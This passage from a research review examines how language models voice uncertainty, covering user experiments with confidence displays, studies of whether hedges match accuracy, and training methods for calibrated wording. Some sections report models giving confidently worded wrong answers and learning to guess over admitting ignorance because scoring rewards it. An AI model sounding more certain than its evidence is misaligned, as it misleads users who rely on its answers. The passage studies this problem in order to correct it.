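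Experiments can record the clicks and searches that chat records leave out. In their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues found that worded hedges had no clear effect on link use. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* describes a similar task in which 192 Americans without medical jobs answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could open the linked sources or use a search panel beside the answer.

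The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

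| Where uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Claims and arguments | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

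None of the three displays made people check more. Word shading raised agreement with the AI, and the diagrams reduced link clicks and searches. The single percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and the diagrams lowered it more. Neither accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly between the groups.

The drop in searching may be less worrying than it looks. People who saw the diagrams searched on 33.9% of wrong answers but only 15.7% of right ones, while people who saw no expression of uncertainty showed no clear difference between the two. If that second group searched on about 34% of both, nearly all of the drop came from right answers, where searching was least useful. The exact rates are uncertain because another analysis in the same paper gives much lower figures for how often the diagram group opened links.

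The researchers suggest that people used the diagrams instead of checking elsewhere. One participant didn't check because the AI tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. But the diagrams also rearranged the answer into a claim with arguments for and against it, and that layout, rather than the percentages, may have made people feel less need to search.

Checking well also seems to have been hard. One participant reported verifying answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, yet got only half of them right. For such a reader, d in the formula is low, and a hedge that prompts another search achieves little. People whose answers expressed no uncertainty already opened links on more than half of the questions, perhaps because the interface displayed the links and search panel prominently. Expressing uncertainty therefore had less room to increase checking than it would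 in an ordinary chatbot.

### Choosing what to check in a long answer

In a long answer, a reader also has to decide which of many statements to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 regular users of language models to read AI-written biographies and explanations and mark anything doubtful. To check names, dates and other concrete details, participants usually searched the web. They preferred to ask the assistant about vague wording or unfamiliar terms, and when a whole passage seemed doubtful, they tended to have it rewritten or to abandon it. They left some doubts unresolved because little depended on them. If this is typical, chat records capture readers' confusion better than their fact-checking.

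The researchers then built U-Lens, an interface that marks words, sentences, passages and apparent contradictions within an answer. For words, sentences and passages, a statistical model estimates the probability that the marked text is factually supported, using signals from when the language model wrote it. The interface subtracts that probability from 1 to get a priority score, so a date with an estimated 30% chance of being supported scores 0.7 and appears above one with an 80% chance, which scores 0.2. Clicking on an item shows what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, such as by searching the web or asking another model.

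Mei and colleagues tested the interface with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each had to prepare an AI answer for a teammate and could check only five items. They did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
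| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The rise in correct judgements was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. U-Lens and the sentence labels relied on the same statistical model, but people using U-Lens wasted almost none of their checks. With a label such as "low support", people had to work out which part of a sentence was doubtful and which of many such sentences to check first. U-Lens users followed its main suggestion for how to check in only 43 of 90 cases, so they weren't simply obeying the interface.

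Six participants worried that focusing on marked items broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Five checks could cover only part of a long answer, so the final text could still contain errors even if few checks were wasted.

The success rate would probably be lower with a better assistant. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers excluded answers that were almost free of errors. When errors are rarer, more of the marked items will be right. Both displays showed uncertainty, so the study is evidence that organising uncertainty well helps, but not that showing it helps.

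### What people learn from seeing an assistant right or wrong

People who use an assistant regularly can judge it by its results as well as its wording. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) studied how people respond to a machine-learning model's accuracy and to the numerical confidence it gives with its predictions. Accuracy, whether stated or observed, generally had a larger effect than confidence on whether people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it, especially once they had seen it perform.

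Before participants saw any results, the confidence signal accounted for about 11% of the variation in how far they believed a prediction, but for less than 1% of the variation in whether they agreed with it and almost none of the variation in trust. Rechkemmer and Yin therefore found that people can understand a confidence signal without acting on it, much as they can read a hedge correctly without rejecting the answer.

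It makes sense for results to count for more over time. Suppose an assistant claims 90% confidence in every answer, and a user initially gives that claim as much weight as having seen ten answers, nine of them right. The user then sees 20 answers, of which 12 are right. Combining the two gives an estimate of

$$\frac{9+12}{10+20}=70\%$$

After 100 answers with the same success rate, the estimate would be 69/110, or about 63%, and the original claim would hardly matter.

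The assistant's description of its accuracy still has some influence on trust. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that trust depended on both stated and observed accuracy, and that the effect of stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people observed. Explaining the stated figure better may not help much. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand but didn't necessarily improve how people relied on it.

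An overall success rate can't show a user which answers to doubt. For that, they have to learn how often hedged answers are wrong, which takes much longer. If an assistant hedges one answer in ten and the user finds out the truth about one in five of those, they need about 1,000 answers to learn the outcome of 20 hedged ones:

$$\frac{20}{0.1\times 0.2}=1{,}000$$

The players in Zhou and colleagues' 50-round game learned what the wording meant after about 20 rounds, but they got feedback every round. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that without feedback, people's reliance on a model depended on how much it agreed with them when they felt confident, until they received information about its overall performance. A user who is confidently wrong could therefore come to trust an assistant that makes the same mistake.

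People can perform better when a model's confidence is informative and they are able to use it. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images. They did better when its confidence tracked its accuracy than when it was always highly confident. The model gave its confidence as a number, and the task was much narrower than a conversation, so this is only indirect evidence about hedges such as "I think".

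### Whether people stop noticing frequent hedges

None of the studies cited here tests whether seeing hedges often leads people to ignore them. Bo and colleagues expected this to happen with a permanent disclaimer but didn't test it. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more on doubtfully worded answers in Japanese, where speakers hedge routinely, but a difference between languages doesn't show that a person's response to hedges changes over time.

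In the chat records, Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged about the same share of answers throughout a conversation. This is at most weak evidence that users don't quickly tire of checking hedged answers, because the figure covers all answers, not just hedged ones. People could also still lose interest in hedges over months of use.

Users might also ignore hedges for a good reason, if hedged answers are right as often as the rest. Habituation would mean that users overlook even informative hedges because they have seen so many. To tell the two apart, researchers could follow people for several weeks and vary how often an assistant hedges while holding constant the share of hedged answers that are wrong. If checking then declined among people who saw more hedges, that would point to habituation.

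### Access to AI and saying "I don't know"

People look things up partly because they realise they don't know the answer, and an assistant can make them less likely to realise this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

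Participants chose whether to see the advice in Studies 1 to 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4. When there was a bonus, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and earned nothing if they declined to answer.

| Study | Bonus | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
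| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without a bonus, people who had no AI advice answered about 28 of every 100 questions correctly, got 55 wrong and declined to answer 17. With AI advice, they answered ten correctly, got 89 wrong and declined one. About half of the 34 additional wrong answers replaced refusals, and the rest replaced right answers. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

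When people had access to advice, the bonus made them ask for it slightly less often and answer more accurately, but it didn't bring refusals back to their earlier level. Under the bonus rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, the average person with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about seven cents for someone without it.

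Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice can't be sensible delegation, but participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. People who expect an assistant to be right most of the time have good reason to answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test advice that is usually right. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one. The researchers also didn't record whether participants consulted other sources.

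From Study 1b onwards, the advice came from 18 stored answers, three for each question, all stated without hedging, such as that a character had a pet falcon. Study 1a used live answers from the same model, whose wording may have varied. The results therefore concern confident errors, and it remains untested whether putting "I'm not sure, but" before the same answers would have led more people to decline.

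In Study 2, people with AI and a bonus rated their confidence at 74 on average. If that rating is roughly a probability, a hedge would have to lower it below 50% before declining became the better choice under the bonus rule. "Likely", which people read as about 72% on average, would probably be too weak.

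## How well models' hedges match their accuracy, and how wording is trained

Some models' hedged answers are wrong more often than others', and models change quickly, so each result below applies to the models named and may not apply to newer ones.

### Testing a phrase against its record

The most direct way to test a model's hedges is to group its answers by the phrase they contain, find what share of each group is right, and compare that share with the probability people attach to the phrase. People read "very likely" as about 84%, so if a model uses it in 50 answers, about 42 should be right. If only 25 are right, the phrase misleads the average reader. A reader who knew the model's record could correct for this by reading "very likely" as 50%. But if answers with "possibly" were also right half the time, even that reader couldn't use the choice between the two phrases to judge which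 answers were more likely to be right.

Zhou and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison for nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models answered four-option exam questions, and most of the prompts asked them to express their certainty. Confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and doubtfully worded ones 32%. The published figures imply that about 45% of all answers were right. The hedges were therefore slightly informative, but "I'm certain" was badly misleading.

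Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared individual phrases. They combined earlier surveys into a table of human readings for 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then asked seven models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to answer questions using phrases from a list. If an answer contains N phrases, its uncertainty score is

$$q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)$$

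where c_i is the value of phrase i, between 0 and 1. The values can come from the human table, or the researchers can fit them to the model's record. To fit them, they look for the values that minimise the average of

$$-z\log c-(1-z)\log(1-c)$$

where c is the average value of the phrases in an answer, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that "very likely" is the only phrase in 50 answers, of which 25 are right. The total is then −25 log c − 25 log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = 0.5, the share of answers that are right. In this simple case, fitting just recovers the phrase's success rate. In practice an answer may contain several phrases, and the method also pulls similarly worded phrases towards each other, so the fitted values are not pure success rates.

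The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions.

| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

An answer with "very likely" has an uncertainty score of about 0.15 by the human table but about 0.64 with the fitted value, which is higher than the score for an answer with "I think". A reader who trusted "very likely" more than "I think" would have ranked them in the wrong order.

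The fitted values shouldn't be read as probabilities, though. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that every answer containing it was wrong, which is hard to believe. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all have the same value, and all 11 values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Unadjusted success rates would be unlikely to follow that pattern, so the values have probably been rescaled. They are better evidence of how the phrases rank than of how often the answers were right. Even the ranking of a rare phrase may depend on a few answers, because the fitting used 300 questions per dataset.

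Duan and colleagues also tested how well the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. With the human readings, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5), meaning its right answers tended to sound more doubtful than its wrong ones. Fitted values raised this to about 0.6. With fitted values, GPT-4o also scored 0.70 on science questions and 0.57 on trivia. The hedges contain some information about accuracy, but ordinary readers can't extract all of it without a table fitted to the model.

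### Whether a phrase reflects the model's own confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and several sizes of Qwen3. They prompted the models to hedge when uncertain. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question repeatedly and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each uncertainty marker over all the sentences containing it.

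The table gives results for four of the models. Each error is the typical gap between a phrase's average confidence, measured on one set of questions, and the model's confidence in individual sentences outside that set. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages divided by their mean.

| Model | Error on similar questions | Error on other kinds of question | Spread between phrases | Agreement in ranking (1 is perfect) |
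|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

GPT-5's phrases predicted its confidence fairly well on similar questions, with an error of 11 percentage points, but poorly when the subject changed. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest errors of all 13 models and one of the two smallest spreads in confidence across phrases. If every phrase goes with roughly the same confidence, any phrase will predict that confidence well, but the reader learns little from which one the model chose.

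Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the ranking score fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For the first two models, whether an answer is hedged at all is probably a better guide to its accuracy than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

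Even a perfectly consistent model could mislead people about the facts. If it always outputs 1896 as the year the Suez Canal opened, this method assigns it complete confidence in the wrong date.

### What a model's stated confidence predicts

Asking a model directly how confident it is doesn't avoid these problems. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and, without advance warning, had to choose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Four models answered without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B again).

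Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted two things, the model's later choice and whether its answer was right:

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{choice}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap averaged 0.16, so the ratings were considerably better at predicting whether a model would keep its answer than whether the answer was right.

This gap could arise simply because models act on their own ratings. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below 60, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even if they barely predicted correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran used the probabilities that the models had assigned to the possible answers, which predicted correctness better than the ratings did in models without extended reasoning. He removed the part of each rating that those probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether a model would withhold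 an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Some of the stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a tendency to give an answer rather than withhold it, unrelated to the evidence that the answer is correct.

The comparison is less clear for the models with extended reasoning, because their answer probabilities were no longer reliably a better guide than their ratings. The ratings had some value in predicting correctness, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77 across all the tests, and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a user who asks "How sure are you?" is partly finding out whether the model would back down. The experiment covered only confidence that models were asked to state, so its results may not apply to hedges they add unprompted.

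### Putting a known probability into words

A model could also have a good estimate but choose the wrong word for it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words by giving nine models the probabilities. Each model received 100 figures, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, supposedly from another system that predicted floods, cancer or sightings of the northern lights. It then chose one of seven expressions for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was.

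The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on whether higher probabilities got stronger words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and two sizes of Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70. The other six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 3, scored lower. GPT-5.4 also chose the same word every time for the same figures, and its words differed from expert definitions by only about eight percentage points on average. If GPT-5.4 hedges badly in conversation, it is probably not because it can't match words like "likely" to probabilities.

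No model scored above 0.40 on describing how certain the prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. This part of the test may have been unfair. For an event with a probability near 50%, the figures had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points in the least certain case and less than two in the most certain. A model that called all of these predictions "somewhat certain" would be roughly right, but the scoring penalises models for leaving words unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored certainty by the variance of the figures, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

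### Doubt in words, refusals and scores

The same model can show very different amounts of doubt depending on the format. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They used short logic stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one. Asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. In 300 such stories, where the facts didn't settle the question, the model wrongly expressed certainty at these rates:

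| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 27% |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The earlier evidence mostly suggested that readers understand numbers better than words. However, numbers were the format Qwen3-4B used worst, at least in this test.

The 80% may exaggerate the difference because Mazzaccara and colleagues' question was ambiguous. They asked how confident the model was about the answer, and the model gave only a number. They counted only a score of 5 as certain, which should have made it easier for the model to pass, but someone who was completely sure that the story left the matter open might reasonably give a 5 too.

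The researchers then found 20 features, or patterns of activity inside the model, linked to expressions of doubt. Amplifying them corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have replied "I don't know", but only one of 241 errors in scores. Suppressing them removed the doubt from answers that the model had rightly hedged. Mazzaccara and colleagues concluded that certainty is the model's default and that doubt has to override it. They tested only this model and note that other researchers have found less overconfidence in larger models and with step-by-step reasoning.

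### Why models hedge so rarely

When assistants weren't asked to express certainty, only about 5% of their answers in Zhou and colleagues' audit contained a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers traced this partly to training on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

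In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models that hadn't been through this training used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while the finished models used more confident phrases. Zhou and colleagues also used an open-source reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with confident openings 0.82, and answers with doubtful openings −1.86.

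Reward models of this kind usually convert a difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one reply to another. By that formula, a plain reply would beat a doubtful one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4.03+1.86)}}\approx 99.7\%$$

The raters' preference against doubtful phrases was much weaker than the reward model's. In the datasets used to train this model, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When raters compared a plain text with a doubtful one, they chose the doubtful text 9% less often. Some of the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways, so even this mild preference may only partly have been about hedging. The reward model seems to have turned it into a strong penalty for the hedge itself.

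This evidence dates from 2023, but models tested since have also tended to sound certain. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that they usually gave decisive answers even when their confidence was very low, unless the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Preference training can't be the whole cause, because versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from before and after that training matched their wording to their confidence about equally badly.

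Tests of model accuracy may contribute as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most such tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right is then worth more on average than admitting ignorance, and developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is then worthwhile when

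$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would cost three points, and a model that was 60% sure would do better to abstain.

This argument explains the lack of refusals better than the lack of hedges. A grader who looks only at the date will give "probably 1869" the same score as "1869", so the usual scoring neither penalizes nor rewards a hedge, and a model gains nothing by hedging only its wrong answers.

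### Asking for better hedges

The cheapest remedy is to change the instructions. Liu and colleagues wanted a model's wording to match its own confidence, which they again measured by repeating the question. Another language model rated how decisive each claim in an answer sounded, from 0 to 1. For an answer with N claims, the faithfulness score is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}_n-\mathrm{conf}_n\bigr|$$

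where dec_n is the decisiveness of claim n and conf_n is the model's confidence in it. Suppose that an answer makes one claim plainly (1.0) with a confidence of 0.6 and another with "possibly" (0.4) and a confidence of 0.5. The two differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is 0.75.

Liu and colleagues averaged each model's scores, giving every level of confidence equal weight. A model that always sounds fully certain would score about 0.5, because its confidence averages 0.5 across the levels.

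Their method, MetaFaith, uses a strong language model to write standing instructions for the model that needs to hedge better. It requires no training and no access to that model's internals. The most successful version of the instructions tells the model that it is very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The table shows average scores over ten datasets for five of the 14 models tested.

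| Model | No request to hedge | Simple request to hedge | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Accuracy stayed about the same for most models. The flattering description of the model's self-knowledge helped, but it may not be the main reason the instructions worked. In a test with four models on one dataset, instructions without it still achieved about 50% to 80% of the improvement over a simple request.

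Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons, and they agreed closely with one another. In each comparison they saw three answers from each version, so they could judge whether the hedging matched how much the answers varied, whereas someone using an assistant usually sees only one answer. The judges were also told to ignore whether the answers were right, and they didn't have to act on any of them. Their preference is good evidence that the wording represented the model's confidence better, but it doesn't show whether people would follow fewer wrong answers.

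The measure can give a low score to a model that consistently admits it doesn't know, because it treats consistent answers as a sign of confidence. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o-mini replied that the author was uncertain, and it gave much the same reply almost every time. The method therefore assigned it a confidence of 1.0, but its wording had a decisiveness of 0.35, so the answer got a faithfulness score of 0.35.

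Liu and Cohan's later results suggest that a simple request to hedge still doesn't produce a reliable vocabulary in newer models such as GPT-5.

### Training against a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on how their wording affects a listener. They had one model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, playing the listener, read each answer with the key fact blanked out, so it had to judge by how confident the answer sounded. It estimated the probability that it would accept the answer, and probabilities above a cut-off counted as acceptance.

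The researchers then compared different answers to the same question and ranked them by outcome:

$$\text{right, accepted}=\text{wrong, rejected}>\text{right, rejected}>\text{wrong, accepted}$$

Suppose a model wrongly dates the Suez Canal to 1896 twice, once with "It was definitely" and once with "I'm not sure, maybe". The listener accepts the confident version and rejects the doubtful one, so training makes the doubtful version more likely. If the date had been right, training would have favoured "It was definitely". A rejected wrong answer ranks the same as an accepted right one, so training rewards the model for matching its wording to its accuracy, not for knowing the answer. Accepting a wrong answer ranks below rejecting a right one, which corresponds to L being greater than G in the break-even rule.

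The researchers trained Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 3 in this way. With the simulated listener, AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. When people were asked to accept or reject answers to trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The 47% is a relative change, so an acceptance rate of 60% for wrong answers would fall to about 32%.

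Hedging is supposed to produce this kind of result. The puzzle experiment had a worse one: hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty didn't help people tell right moves from wrong ones. But hedges may not explain all of the improvement here. The trained models also replied "I don't know" more often to questions they would probably have got wrong, which left people fewer wrong answers to accept. When the models were right, they added detail and sounded more authoritative. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so this habit would become dangerous if a model's confidence stopped matching its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

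There is some evidence that the training carries over to other questions. Training only on trivia raised models' truthfulness scores by 28 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These models are all old now, and the people in the test judged trivia answers with nothing at stake.

### Training on the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used readers' forecasts, a finer signal than a listener's decision to accept or reject. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads a model's note about a patient might put the chance of condition A at 70% and of condition B at 30%.

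Training has two steps. In the first, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model merges them into one, turning agreement between them into statements of confidence. If 18 of 20 paragraphs date the Suez Canal to 1869, the merged paragraph might give that date with 90% confidence. The model then learns to write paragraphs like the merged ones. In the second step, a reader, or a stand-in for one, forecasts the answer to a related question after reading the model's text. The model's reward is

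$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader of text z gives to y, the right answer to question x. Suppose that there are two possible diagnoses and that A is right in 70% of cases like this one. The table shows the average reward for different forecasts.

| Reader's forecast for A | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.76 |
| 99% | −1.39 |

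The reward is highest when the reader ends up 70% confident. A text that makes the reader 90% confident gets a lower reward than one that leaves the reader with no idea, and a text that makes the reader nearly certain gets an even lower one.

The reward is also higher when a model's wording helps readers tell which answers are more likely to be correct. If readers are 70% confident in every answer and 70% of the answers are correct, the model is calibrated and its average reward is −0.61. If its wording instead makes them 95% confident in half of the answers and 45% confident in the rest, and both figures match how often those answers are correct, the average reward rises to −0.44.

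Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In tests with human and simulated readers, it was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement extended to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which it hadn't been trained on. The tests measured what readers believed after reading, which is closer to the purpose of a hedge than a judge's preference between two wordings, but they didn't measure what readers would do.

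Because this method trains the model to improve the reader's forecast, it could in principle correct for readers who take "very likely" to mean less than the writer intended. The model would learn to use the phrase when the probability matches what readers typically take it to mean. But if Ana takes "likely" to mean 60% and Chloe takes it to mean 90%, as in the earlier hypothetical, no single use of the word would give both of them calibrated forecasts. Training with a simulated reader also risks teaching the model to suit that reader's interpretation rather than a person's.

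None of the 2026 tests described above included the models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues or Band and colleagues trained, so the poor results in those tests aren't evidence against either method.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules now call for much of what these methods are meant to teach. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which recommends conversational hedges over percentages, a model should, as a rule of thumb, express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. That would rule out hedging every sentence, and it fits the evidence that hedges are most useful when a mistake would have serious consequences.

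OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above a hedged wrong one, whereas LACIE's training scores a wrong answer that the listener rejects above a right answer that the listener rejects. OpenAI's order makes more sense for a user, who can still check a right answer that was hedged unnecessarily. LACIE's order is more useful for teaching a model where to hedge, because it gives full credit for hedging an error.

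In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. This is close to the faithfulness that Liu and colleagues measured. A model that was confident in a wrong date could meet that request and still mislead the user, but Anthropic also asks that Claude's uncertainty be calibrated to the evidence.

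These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models can fall short of that. In Liu and Cohan's tests, the confidence behind GPT-5's phrases varied considerably between subjects. The climate panel and intelligence agencies assign percentages to words such as "likely" for their writers. Neither company's rules do this, so an assistant that follows them may still mean something different by such a word than its user does.
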